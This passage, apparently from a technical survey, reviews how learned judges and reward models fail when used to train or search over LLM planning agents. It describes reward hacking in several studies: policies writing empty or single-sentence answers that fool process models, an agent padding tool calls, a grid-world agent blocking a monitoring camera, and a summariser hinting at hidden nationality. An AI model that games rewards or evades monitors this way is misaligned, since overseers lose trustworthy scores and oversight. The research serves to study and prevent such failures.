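A judge's accuracy may also change with the agent it judges. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) examines errors that depend on the agent's version, using data that includes the recorded work of 35 coding agents. If the effect is large, a judge's accuracy on one version of an agent is weak evidence of its accuracy on the next.

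### Choosing between single steps

*Agent-RewardBench*, which is unrelated to the similarly named *AgentRewardBench*, tests judges on single steps. Men, Jin and colleagues (2025) built it from 1,136 pairs of possible next steps, many with images, in settings including websites, household robots, driving and travel planning. The judge sees the situation and two responses and picks the better one, so random guessing would again be right 50% of the time.

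Gemini 1.5 Pro had the best overall average, at 61.6%. GPT-4o was close behind at 61.4% and did best on planning, with 73.2% across planning tasks and 76.2% on travel planning. All these models date from 2024, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones.

The safety results are still useful because many are far below chance. GPT-4o scored 39.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 22.4%. On web pages with deceptive pop-ups, GPT-4o chose the safe step only 17.5% of the time. Training an agent on those judgments would push it towards clicking on the pop-ups, whereas random guesses would only add noise. The selection of pairs probably lowered the scores, since Men and colleagues kept pairs that three smaller models had found moderately or very difficult.

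### Can a language model check its own plans?

The planner can also judge its own plans, and in symbolic planning, VAL can measure exactly how accurate those judgments are. In *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) had GPT-4 write a plan, check it, and try again if it found a fault, for up to 15 rounds. They also ran the same loop with VAL as the checker.

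Stechly and colleagues used Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, a disguised version that replaces the usual names with other words. In a separate test of GPT-4 as a verifier, it accepted 18.6% of the invalid Blocksworld plans and rejected 15.5% of the valid ones. In the disguised version, it rejected 100 of 103 valid plans. They concluded that a language model should propose plans and a sound verifier should check them. They also found that detailed criticism made little difference. With no feedback, GPT-4 solved 72% of the Blocksworld problems when the verifier VAL picked from 25 attempts.

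Almost two years later, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, got much better results with Gemini 1.5 Pro:

| Model and domain | First plan | Model checks itself | VAL checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 87% |
| GPT-4, Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Blocksworld | 49.8% | 89.3% | 91.5% |
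| Gemini 1.5 Pro, Mystery Blocksworld | 22.3% | 37.8% | 37.3% |

The model had improved, but the prompt mattered too. It included the definition of every action and instructions to go through the plan one action at a time, look up the preconditions, check them and write down the resulting state. In effect, Gemini carried out VAL's procedure in words. For the results in the table, it also checked each plan five times and took a majority vote.

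On slightly larger Blocksworld problems, most of the improvement depended on the definitions and step-by-step instructions in the prompt. With the full prompt, a single check raised accuracy from 55.7% to 79.5%. Without the definitions and instructions, accuracy rose only from 56.1% to 57.5%. Most of the remaining errors occurred because the model accepted an invalid plan, which ends the loop.

Bohnet and colleagues recommend self-critique partly because most planning tasks of interest have no perfect checker. But their best results depend on a complete list of preconditions, and with such a list VAL could check the plans exactly. Web tasks and holiday planning have no such list, so the results on web agents are a better guide for those tasks.

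Their models date from October 2024, and newer ones can probably handle small Blocksworld problems. GPT-5.2 made no mistakes on them in tests by Fan and colleagues, and a model that can write such plans can very likely check them. Small models can also learn to judge plans, as those trained by Pisano and Navigli did. Even planners that seem unable to judge plans may contain usable knowledge. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) finds that a trained planner's internal activity can distinguish valid actions from invalid ones even when the probabilities it assigns to them do not. A reward model that read this activity directly might do better than one that prompted the planner for a judgment.

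## What goes wrong when a planner is trained against a learned reward?

The errors in the previous section occurred when judges scored recorded trajectories. Training a planner on a judge's scores changes the kind of trajectory the planner produces, and therefore what the judge has to score. This usually leads to over-optimisation, in which the score keeps rising after true performance has levelled off or begun to fall.

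Only some of the evidence comes from planning. Researchers have observed training failures directly in a video-editing agent and in small path-finding and grid-world planners. The best-measured over-optimisation curves come from chat models, and the best evidence on combining step scores comes from mathematics, so we can only infer that these findings apply to planners.

### How training finds a judge's mistakes

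Suppose a planner writes four equally good trajectories, and the judge scores three of them 0.50 and the fourth 0.55 because it contains a needless tool call. Judges repeatedly favored needless tool calls on Plan-RewardBench. GRPO magnifies small score differences within a group, so the judge's error determines the whole update. As a planner becomes more reliable, more of its groups should contain equally good trajectories, and judge errors may make up a growing share of what it learns.

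Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for a mild version of the problem. Let the judge's score X̂ be the true quality X plus independent noise Z, with both normally distributed. The expected true quality of a trajectory that scores x̂ is then

E[X] + (x̂ − E[X] − E[Z]) × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

If the noise varies as much as the true quality does, only half of any rise in the score reflects better quality. With noise of this kind, true quality still never falls as the score rises. But Gao and colleagues did see it fall, so simple noise can't be the whole explanation.

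Training also moves the policy away from the data on which the judge was accurate. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes how strong optimisation pushes a policy towards outputs that were rare in the judge's training data, where superficial signs of quality dominate the score. For example, a judge might learn from agents that made between 5 and 20 tool calls, and the agents that made more calls may have done better work. A preference for tool calls does little harm within that range. But a policy trained on the judge's scores can go on to make 100 calls, and nothing in the judge's training data shows whether that is too many.

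An obvious remedy is to label some of the policy's new trajectories and retrain the reward model on them. Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, call such alternating training essential but leave it to future work. The main drawback is that every round needs new labels. A validator can label PDDL plans automatically, but travel plans would need people or a stronger judge. Wang, Tian and colleagues also warn that a policy and its judge can adapt to each other and end up with the same blind spots.

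### The over-optimisation curve

Gao and colleagues measured over-optimisation on general written instructions, using models of the GPT-3 family. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then used PPO to train a policy on a proxy's scores while tracking the policy's gold score.

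The gold score rose and then fell, following the curve

R(d) = d(α − β log d), where d = √KL(π ‖ π_init)

R is the gain in gold score from the starting policy, π_init, to the trained policy, π. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart the two policies are. It is the average of log(π(y) / π_init(y)) over the responses y that the trained policy generates. The fitted constant α describes how quickly the gold score rises, and β describes how quickly over-optimisation reduces the gain.

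Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d\* = e^(α/β − 1), where the gain is βd\*. With the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when d = 2.72 and falls back to zero at d = 7.39. The formula is unreliable near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. Best-of-N sampling gives a differently shaped curve, which the next section covers.

Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed useful for longer. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A more capable policy, with 6 billion parameters, gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but it did not over-optimise sooner in this experiment, as its gold score peaked at almost the same distance.

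The standard remedy is to penalise the policy for drifting from the starting model, so that training maximises the average reward minus a constant times the KL divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that the penalty worked like stopping training early. At a given KL divergence, the penalised policy had a higher proxy score but no measurably higher gold score. They caution that this result may depend heavily on the training settings. The penalty also discourages real improvements that would take the policy far from the starting model.

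A developer can also decide when to stop training by measuring true performance on held-out tasks at intervals and keeping the best version. VAL makes this easy for PDDL plans, but for a holiday planner each measurement may need human labels. Choosing repeatedly on the same tasks also makes the final performance figure slightly too favourable.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same over-optimisation formula also fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model, such as DPO. It uses GPT-4's preferences in place of a gold score. Correcting for length did not remove the over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

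Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, added what Gao and colleagues had not pinned down, the effect of the amount of preference data. In a simplified model, they proved that the gain in true reward is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Here K is the permitted KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the standard deviation of true reward across responses, and p the fraction of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, allowing more divergence cannot raise this limit. Collecting more data helps only slowly, because a thousand times as many comparisons justify only about 6.9 more units of divergence (log 1,000 ≈ 6.9).

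Aouad and colleagues tested the law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97% to 99% of the variation in performance. They selected or reweighted a fixed model's responses and did not train a policy step by step. The proof also assumes the comparisons were chosen in advance, so it doesn't rule out doing better by labelling the policy's latest outputs.

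None of these experiments involved planners. Divergence adds up over everything a model writes, so an agent that acts for dozens of turns can reach a divergence limit taken from chat even if its behavior at each turn has changed only slightly.

### A video-editing agent that stopped finishing

The clearest case in a planning agent dates from October 2026. Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026), in *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, trained Qwen3.5-9B to edit film trailers. The agent inspects clips with media tools, makes its decisions and saves the result as a file. It has at most 100 turns. There were 716 training tasks from 43 films and 81 test tasks from six other films, divided into four types:

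| Task | What the agent does | Who scores the result |
|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | Picks the shots that belong in a passage | A program |
| Narrative Sequencing | Puts shuffled shots in order | A program |
| Rough Cut | Chooses where each shot starts and ends | A program (40%) and a language model (60%) |
| Fine Cut | Adds dialogue, music and transitions, then renders the video | A language model |

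Zhao and colleagues first trained the agent with GRPO on these outcome scores alone. They then added a process reward from a second language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, which rated every turn −1, 0 or +1. Three ratings were averaged for each turn. The advantage of turn t in rollout i became

Aᵢ,ₜ = Aᵢ(outcome) + λ Aᵢ,ₜ(process)

The process term compares a turn's rating with the ratings of other rollouts for the same task at the same turn number, and λ sets the term's weight. One run kept λ at 0.5 for all 50 updates. Another kept it at 0.5 for 20 updates, then reduced it along a cubic curve to 0.0625 at update 25 and zero at update 30.

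With the fixed weight, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell after update 30. The final models scored as follows on the test tasks, averaged over four attempts:

| Task | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | λ reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Content Selection | 0.657 | 0.821 | 0.482 | 0.804 |
| Narrative Sequencing | 0.303 | 0.500 | 0.46 | 0.552 |
| Rough Cut | 0.205 | 0.356 | 0.276 | 0.348 |
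| Fine Cut | 0.152 | 0.201 | 0.239 | 0.293 |
| All tasks | 0.284 | 0.413 | 0.334 | 0.447 |

The fixed-weight score for Narrative Sequencing was calculated from the overall average and the other three scores. In Content Selection, the fixed-weight agent did worse than the untrained one and about as well as an agent that selected every shot, which would score 0.478.

The agent's behaviour explains much of the damage:

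| Per rollout | Untrained | Outcome only | Fixed λ | λ reduced to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns | 41.7 | 45.1 | 82.4 | 56.9 |
| Tool calls | 61.4 | 52.2 | 165.8 | 99.5 |
| Cut off by a limit | 1.5% | 0.3% | 44.1% | 6.2% |

The fixed-weight agent kept gathering evidence and often ran out of budget before delivering anything. It spent about 85 turns putting shots in order, as many as on a complete sound edit. With outcome reward alone, ordering shots took 32 turns.

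Zhao and colleagues suggest that the process reward first taught useful habits, such as looking at the footage, and that the agent later overused them. This is plausible because the judge's instructions give +1 for new, relevant information and 0 for routine file operations. Suppose eight rollouts reach turn 30. Seven inspect another clip and get +1, while one writes its answer file and gets 0. The process advantage for writing the file is −2.47, or −1.24 after multiplying by λ. If half the rollouts eventually succeed, including this one, its outcome advantage is only +0.94, so training would discourage the turn that completed the task. The instructions penalise repetition only when the agent issues the same command and gets matching output three turns in a row, so an agent can avoid the penalty by looking at slightly different frames each time.

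Reducing λ to zero mostly solved this problem and kept some of the benefit. The gain over outcome reward was largest in Fine Cut, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293, possibly because long edits mix good and bad turns. An outcome reward gives every turn in a rollout the same credit, and in Fine Cut the judge rated 17% of the untrained agent's turns as good and 36% as bad. In the three shorter tasks, most non-neutral turns were good, so uniform credit did less harm.

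The evidence is stronger for the failure than for the remedy. Only programs score Content Selection and Narrative Sequencing, so the losses there don't depend on a language model's judgment. The gain in Fine Cut depends on the judgment of Gemini 3.1 Pro, an outcome judge from the same family as the process judge. Each method had only one training run, and the researchers chose the interval from 20 to 30 after seeing where the fixed-weight run failed. A developer with a new task would probably need a similar trial run and an outcome reward good enough to use alone for the rest of training.

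### Adding, averaging or taking the worst step

In the video-editing experiment, the process term compared turns with each other, so adding turns did not automatically raise the reward. Many systems instead add up the step scores, which rewards padding. If a process model gives every step 0.9, a six-step plan scores 5.4, and adding four harmless steps raises its score to 9.0.

| Plan | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
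|---|---|---|---|
| Six steps at 0.9 | 5.4 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Ten steps at 0.9, four of them padding | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Five steps at 0.9, one serious error at 0.1 | 4.6 | 0.77 | 0.10 |
| The same plan with four steps of padding | 8.2 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| One step at 0.9, then stop | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

If the step scores are summed, a broken plan with padding beats a correct plan without it. Taking the mean removes most of the reward for length, but padding still hides the error a little, raising the broken plan's score from 0.77 to 0.82. Adding steps can't raise the minimum, but a planner that makes one sensible move and stops scores as well as one that solves the problem, as the last row shows. Potential-based shaping also protects against circular padding.

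Cheng and colleagues compared the sum and the minimum in training on mathematics problems. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the credit for a step is the sum of its own score and all later ones. Their method, PURE, gives every step up to and including the worst one a credit equal to the lowest score, and later steps get none. To implement it, they multiply each score rᵢ by the weight

exp(−rᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ/T)

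and then add up as usual. With T = 0.1, as in their experiments, and step scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, the worst step gets 99.9% of the weight.

They trained a process model on the human step labels in PRM800K and used it to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B:

| Training signal | Average accuracy on five benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None (the starting model) | 39.5% |
| Step scores, summed | About 30% by step 80 |
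| Step scores, minimum | 49.3% |
| Checked final answers only | 48.3% |
| Minimum, plus checked answers for a tenth of the problems | 53.3% |

Training on the sum of the step scores collapsed at step 25. The process model tended to score introductory thinking higher than attempted solutions, so the policy learned to think about problems without solving them. Training on the minimum step score delayed reward hacking until about step 270, when the policy started to write empty responses or irrelevant ones such as "Thank you". The process model gave these responses high scores because it reads from left to right and scores each step before it can tell that nothing follows.

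Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems prevented this in the main experiment, but required about 800 known answers. The extra accuracy is less certain than the average suggests, because nearly all of it came from one benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60.0% to 82.5%. The table also reports the best saved version of each minimum-based or answer-checked model, so it doesn't show how the model changed later.

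Checking the final answers did not guarantee stable training, either. In another run, Cheng and colleagues doubled the process rewards, and the policy began to write long, repetitive solutions that still ended in the right answer. Training collapsed within five updates. Giving these solutions no reward did not help much, because the policy learned kinds of repetition that the detector missed. Early stopping would require saving versions often, because a collapse could happen entirely within the 50 updates between saves in these experiments.

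No planning experiment has made the same comparison. The minimum may work less well in planning, because it still penalises a detour that the planner has recovered from.

### High scores for fluent mistakes

A good rule for combining scores can't correct for a process model that gives high scores to bad steps. In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) tested how well the Skywork and Qwen families of mathematics process models distinguish sound reasoning from text that merely looks like it.

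In the first test, rewording an existing solution without changing its mathematics usually moved the score by less than 0.1, as it should. Inserting a false assumption should have lowered the score sharply, but many of the corrupted solutions kept high scores. The average drop was 0.78 for the Qwen model and only 0.15 for the Skywork model. Both models also failed to detect many solutions that belonged to a different question. The paper's text and summary table are inconsistent about which model did better at this.

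Tiwari and colleagues then used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with process scores as the only reward. With the Skywork model, the reward rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen model, the reward reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The policy trained with the Qwen model had learned to write only one sentence, saying that it would solve the problem step by step. This sentence scored well because the Qwen model mainly detects errors, and the sentence contains none.

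To find out what the Skywork model was rewarding, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions to new problems. Training had raised the average score from 0.246 to 0.641, and rewording lowered it to 0.472. They conclude that style accounted for 43% of the gain. The other 57% remained after rewording, but accuracy was too low for correct reasoning to explain most of it.

The rewording results also show the danger of testing a reward model only on ordinary data. A larger Skywork model barely reacted to rewording in the first test, but after training, the policy produced text for which wording mattered a great deal. The experiment is extreme, though, because such a small policy could solve hardly any of the problems and so had few correct solutions to reinforce. A planner that already succeeds half the time would have more to learn from an imperfect reward model.

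Tiwari and colleagues suggest combining process models that have different weaknesses. If the reward is the lower of two models' scores, the policy has to score well on both. A model that predicts success, as Skywork's does, should give a low score to a sentence that solves nothing, even if an error-finding model gives it 1.0. An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, and it can't correct a mistake that all its models share. It also tends to penalise unusual but good plans, because one low score is enough to lower the reward. Aouad and colleagues list ensembles and similar cautious scoring among the methods known to reduce over-optimisation, but Tiwari and colleagues did not train a policy with an ensemble.

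By analogy, these results suggest a risk for planners. A travel plan can include a confident claim that the agent checked the opening hours when it did not, and the judges of web agents in the previous section accepted such claims. How far a planner would learn to exploit this in training has yet to be measured.

### When every plan comes out the same

Some training failures occur even with an exact reward. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2025) treats planning as finding a path through a graph. In Blocksworld, each arrangement of the blocks is a node and each legal move is an edge. A very small transformer learns first from example paths, then by reinforcement learning that rewards it for producing valid paths.

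With policy gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, if a valid path earns a reward of 1 and an invalid one 0, with no other terms, the training loss is the same as for imitating the valid paths the model has just written. Unlike in ordinary imitation, the model keeps finding new valid paths, but it also gets more practice at paths it already prefers.

In the problem with two independent towers, A on B and C on D, either tower can be built first. Suppose a planner builds A's tower first in 60% of its attempts, C's tower first in 20%, and fails in the remaining 20%. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, the average reward is 0.8, and both valid orders score 0.2 above it. The expected push toward each order is its frequency times that margin, or 0.12 for the common one and 0.04 for the rare one. Training therefore widens the gap between their frequencies, although the two plans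 are equally good.

The loss of variety continues after the model stops making mistakes. Each sampled path becomes slightly more likely at the expense of the others, and these chance differences build up. Wang, Shen and colleagues proved that, on average, the model never moves back towards an even choice among the valid next steps. In their experiment on a random graph with 100 nodes, the model ended up writing only one path for each problem. Accuracy on new problems fell as variety disappeared. They report that the predicted behaviours also appear on a Blocksworld graph.

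The proof covers the plain method, which doesn't subtract a group average. If the reward is exact, GRPO should avoid the final stage, because it learns nothing from a group in which every plan earns 1. A learned reward removes this protection, since a neural network will seldom give different trajectories exactly the same score. The planner would then drift towards whichever valid plan the network scores highest.

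A penalty for drifting from the starting model preserves variety but limits accuracy. If the penalty has strength λ, the trained probability of a next step is proportional to its starting probability times exp(p/λ), where p is the chance that the step belongs to a valid path. Suppose the starting model gives the only useful step a probability of 0.1 and a useless one 0.9. Training can raise the useful step's probability only to 0.45 when λ = 0.5, but to more than 0.99 when λ = 0.1. A penalty therefore works best when the starting model is fairly good, as Wang, Shen and colleagues conclude.

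One proposed alternative is Q-learning, which estimates the value of each possible next step as the immediate reward plus the value of the best step after it. This keeps all valid paths available, but it is sensitive to the design of the reward. When the only reward was 1 for a completely valid path, the estimates for different steps became equal and accuracy fell almost to zero, probably because an impossible jump brings no immediate penalty and can land on a node that looks close to the goal. With a process reward of 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for each impossible move, the model learned the structure of the graph and did better on new problems than the policy gradient model.

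This process reward is a rule, so it requires a program that can recognise impossible moves. It also doesn't measure efficiency. According to the theorem, every legal move that leaves the goal reachable gets a value of 1. In Blocksworld any arrangement can be reached from any other, so the first move of the Sussman detour would get the same value as the first move of the shortest plan.

### Cheating that takes several steps

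A reward can also fail even when each step looks acceptable. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) defines multi-step reward hacking as an undesired strategy that gets a high total reward and requires at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

In one of their examples, an agent on a grid has to push one of two blocks into a hole. It earns 1 for each block that goes in and loses 0.01 per move. A camera monitors the hole, and the episode ends when it detects a block falling in. The agent can push one block in front of the camera to obstruct its view, then put both blocks in the hole. If the intended plan takes 10 moves, it earns 0.9. If the plan that blocks the camera takes 30, it earns 1.7. Blocking the camera earns nothing by itself, but ordinary reinforcement learning gives that earlier move credit for the second block.

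The remedy, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), stops this flow of credit. The agent learns to choose the action a in state s that maximises

r(s, a) + approval(s, a)

where r is the immediate reward and approval is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be later. Rewards from later steps don't count. Blocking the camera then pays only if the overseer thinks in advance that it is a good idea. In the grid world, an agent trained in this way put one block in the hole and left the camera alone.

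MONA also worked with a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, which had to write tests for a programming task and then code that passed them. The first step was rewarded for correct tests, whether or not they covered the whole task. Ordinary training produced correct but very simple tests and poor code that passed them. With MONA, the model's measured reward was lower, but its code did better on a separate set of good tests. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards influenced earlier choices.

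The approval must not depend on what happens after the action. In a third task, the agent summarised a loan application, leaving out the applicant's nationality, and then used the summary to decide on the loan. When Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by letting a frozen model finish the task, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the tone of the summary. Trial-run labels like those in *Math-Shepherd* therefore cannot serve as a source of approval, although they need no human labelling of steps.

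MONA does not prevent cheating in a single step, such as writing code that hard-codes the expected test answers. It also keeps the agent from learning good strategies that the overseer doesn't foresee. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advised against using it on the systems of early 2025 and presented it as preparation for much more capable ones.

For planners, the quality of the overseer's approval matters most. In the grid world, agents with a less accurate overseer had to look several steps ahead to solve the task, and looking further ahead eventually led them to cheat again. On the Sussman problem, an overseer who counts completed parts of the goal would approve of immediately putting B onto C. A fully myopic agent would learn to make that move, because the extra moves needed later would not affect its reward for that step.

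## What goes wrong when search picks the plan the reward model likes best?

Search can exploit a reward model's mistakes without changing the planner's weights. Keeping the highest-scoring of many sampled plans favours good plans, but also plans that the reward model overrates. Suppose ten plans are equally good, and their scores equal their true quality plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. On average, the highest score will be about 0.15 too high. With a hundred plans, it will be about 0.25 too high. *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt* (2026) derives this bias for beam search and shows that it grows with the noise and the number of candidates. It is a form of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

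The bias does no harm if the plans really are equally good. It matters when an overrated plan displaces a better one.

### How a score steers a search

Best-of-N scores only finished plans, while beam search scores partial plans at every step. The planner writes K partial plans, the program keeps the b plans with the highest scores, and the planner extends each of those in K/b ways. The program never returns to a plan it has deleted. In the Sussman problem, if the score counts how many parts of the goal have been achieved, a search that keeps only one plan after two actions will delete the start of the six-action solution.

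Monte Carlo tree search can return to a neglected branch. In each state s, it picks the action a with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + w √(ln N(s) / N(s, a))

where Q(s, a) is the estimated future reward, N(s) counts visits to the state, N(s, a) counts how often the search has tried the action there, and w sets the weight on exploration. Suppose w is 1 and the search has visited a state ten times. An action with Q = 0.6 and eight tries gets 1.14, while one with Q = 0.4 and two tries gets 1.47, so the search tries the second action next. However, Q comes from the reward model, so a branch that the model consistently overrates will still attract most of the visits.

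*Reasoning with Language Model is Planning with World Model* (Hao, Gu et al., 2023) introduced RAP, an early system in which a single language model proposes actions, predicts their results and helps to score them. RAP uses Monte Carlo tree search. In each simulation, it repeatedly chooses the action with the highest immediate reward until the plan ends, then uses the rewards along the path to update the estimated value, Q, of each action on it.

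In Blocksworld, the reward combines the log probability that the model assigns to an action with a bonus for each goal condition met in the predicted state. For logic problems, the reward is the probability that the model answers "Yes" when asked whether a step is correct.

With LLaMA-33B and 20 rounds of search, RAP solved every Blocksworld problem that needed two actions, 88% of those that needed four and 42% of those that needed six. When the same model wrote ten complete plans per problem, at least one plan was valid for 23% of the two-action problems, 7% of the four-action problems and none of the six-action problems. The scores don't account for all of the improvement, because RAP also limited the model to actions that were legal in the predicted state. In one example, RAP first achieved the goal's parts in the wrong order, as in the Sussman problem, then found a valid plan by trying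 other branches. Hao and colleagues note that the model's own probabilities are less reliable when the goal is far away. In the harder of two test settings, RAP with the larger Llama-2 70B and ten rounds of search solved 67% of two-action problems and 9% of twelve-action problems.

### Why most accepted plans can be invalid

Suppose 2% of a planner's plans are valid, and a judge accepts 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones. Out of 1,000 plans, the judge accepts 19 of the 20 valid plans and 98 of the 980 invalid ones. Only 19 of the 117 accepted plans, or 16%, are valid.

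| Change | Valid plans written | Valid plans accepted | Invalid plans accepted | Share of accepted plans that are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 95% | 10% | 16% |
| Judge misses no valid plan | 2% | 100% | 10% | 17% |
| Stricter judge | 2% | 95% | 1% | 66% |
| Much stricter judge | 2% | 95% | 0.1% | 95% |
| Better planner | 20% | 95% | 10% | 70% |
| Much better planner | 50% | 95% | 10% | 90% |

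When the reward model accepts 95% of valid plans and 10% of invalid ones, acceptance multiplies the odds that a plan is valid by 95/10 = 9.5. With a weak planner, those odds start so low that accepting fewer invalid plans helps far more than accepting the last few valid ones.

Sampling more plans does not raise this ceiling. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact probability of success when a program samples N plans and submits a random one of those the judge accepts:

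success = (a / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ)

Here s is the probability that the judge accepts a plan, and a is the probability that a plan is both valid and accepted. In the example, s is 0.117 and a is 0.019.

| Plans sampled | At least one is valid | The submitted plan is valid |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 12% |
| 50 | 64% | 16% |
| 100 | 87% | 16% |

These figures assume that every problem is equally hard. But a planner may do well on some problems and almost never solve others, and the ceiling is lowest on the hard problems, where people most want search to help. In Iyengar's data, Llama-3-8B succeeded in 27% of attempts, averaged over the mathematics problems. If the problems were all equally hard, ten attempts at each would solve 96% of them, but ten attempts solved only 61%.

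Using several judges helps only if they make different mistakes. On the mathematics benchmark MATH-500, a third of the wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of eight language-model judges. Iyengar compared a single call to a random judge with a majority vote over nine calls. The vote raised acceptance of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but it raised acceptance of wrong answers by a larger factor, from 50.7% to 53.4%. The vote helped on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, adding 4.8 percentage points with 64 candidates.

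A judge's error rate also depends on the planner. In tests on programming problems, Iyengar found that existing unit tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs by the weak model Vicuna-7B and 31% of those by GPT-4o. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found that a program that passed such tests was more likely to be wrong if a weaker model wrote it. The two findings are compatible because a strong model writes fewer wrong programs. Suppose the tests accept 95% of correct programs. If a weak model is right 2% of the time and 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 56% of its accepted programs are correct. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, about 97% are.

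### How accurate does the judge need to be?

Chen, White and colleagues (2024), in *When is Tree Search Useful for LLM Planning?*, measured how accurate a judge must be for search to be worthwhile. The tasks were to write database queries and short programs that solve grade-school math problems, so the results concern planning only in a broad sense. CodeLlama-13B wrote the programs, and the researchers compared three ways of using a judge's scores: picking the best of five programs, revising a program repeatedly, and tree search.

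To control accuracy, they simulated a judge that gave the true score most of the time and inverted it otherwise. Tree search did worse than the other methods when the judge was at most 80% accurate, and began to beat them at about 90%. It was also at least 10 to 20 times slower. One likely reason for the high threshold is that errors accumulate. If a search must make six correct choices in a row and cannot recover from a mistake, it succeeds 26% of the time with 80% accuracy per choice, 53% with 90% and 94% with 99%.

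Real judges mostly fell short. Given one correct and one incorrect program, GPT-4 Turbo scored the correct one higher about 76% of the time on database queries and 94% on mathematics. Showing GPT-3.5 Turbo whether each program ran and what it returned raised its accuracy on one set of queries from 67% to 90%. A trained judge reached 88.5% on the same set. With that judge, picking the best of five programs solved 70.3% of the problems, while tree search solved 67.5%.

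The 90% threshold is an older result for particular tasks and models, and the base-rate calculation shows why no single threshold could hold everywhere. Iyengar's more recent analysis also found that the best way to use a judge depends on how many attempts a software agent makes at each problem. With one attempt, filtering the agent's patches with a language-model judge lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct patches and there was no other patch to submit. Using no filter worked best for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter one for four or more. These data come from a 32-billion-parameter agent, and the mathematics and science results above come from Llama-3.1-70B, so they do not show whether the strongest judges of late 2026 are accurate enough for tree search.

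### When more search makes results worse

*Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compares beam search with independent sampling, counting a problem as solved if at least one finished solution is correct. The table shows how many percentage points beam search was ahead or behind for DeepSeekMath 7B on the MATH benchmark.

| Scorer and difficulty | One finished solution | 32 finished solutions |
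|---|---|---|
| Value model, easiest problems | +11.6 | −3.1 |
| Value model, hardest problems | +7.0 | −23.9 |
| Process model, easiest problems | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Process model, hardest problems | +2.5 | −37.8 |

Beam search led at first because it focused on promising solutions, but independent sampling overtook it at between 4 and 32 solutions, depending on the setting. The main cause was pruning, which independent sampling doesn't do. In 77% to 89% of failed searches with the value model, beam search had at some point deleted every partial solution that could still have led to a right answer. These experiments cover only mathematics, but the measure would also suit PDDL planning, where VAL can find a valid plan in the final pool if there is one.

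Choosing from more finished answers can also make the chosen answer worse. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, show that as the number of candidates (N) grows, the expected true quality of the best-of-N answer either keeps moving in one direction or changes direction exactly once. If it rises and then falls, they call the turning point the hacking threshold. Their experiments tested small models on summaries and general instructions, not planning or mathematics.

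The reason for the fall is that a larger N concentrates the choice on the very highest scores. The chance that the winner comes from the top 5% of the judge's score distribution is 1 − 0.95ᴺ, which is 40% for N = 10 and 92% for N = 50. Suppose a travel plan's true quality equals its percentile in the judge's ranking, from 0 to 1, except that the top 5% of plans are worthless because they contain false claims that impress the judge. The expected quality of the winner is then N/(N + 1) × 0.95ᴺ⁺¹:

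| N | Expected true quality |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 |
| 50 | 0.07 |

In one experiment, Khalaf and colleagues deliberately made the judge's scores misleading for the top 5% of 60,000 summaries. A more cautious selection rule gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N when N was about 50 or more.

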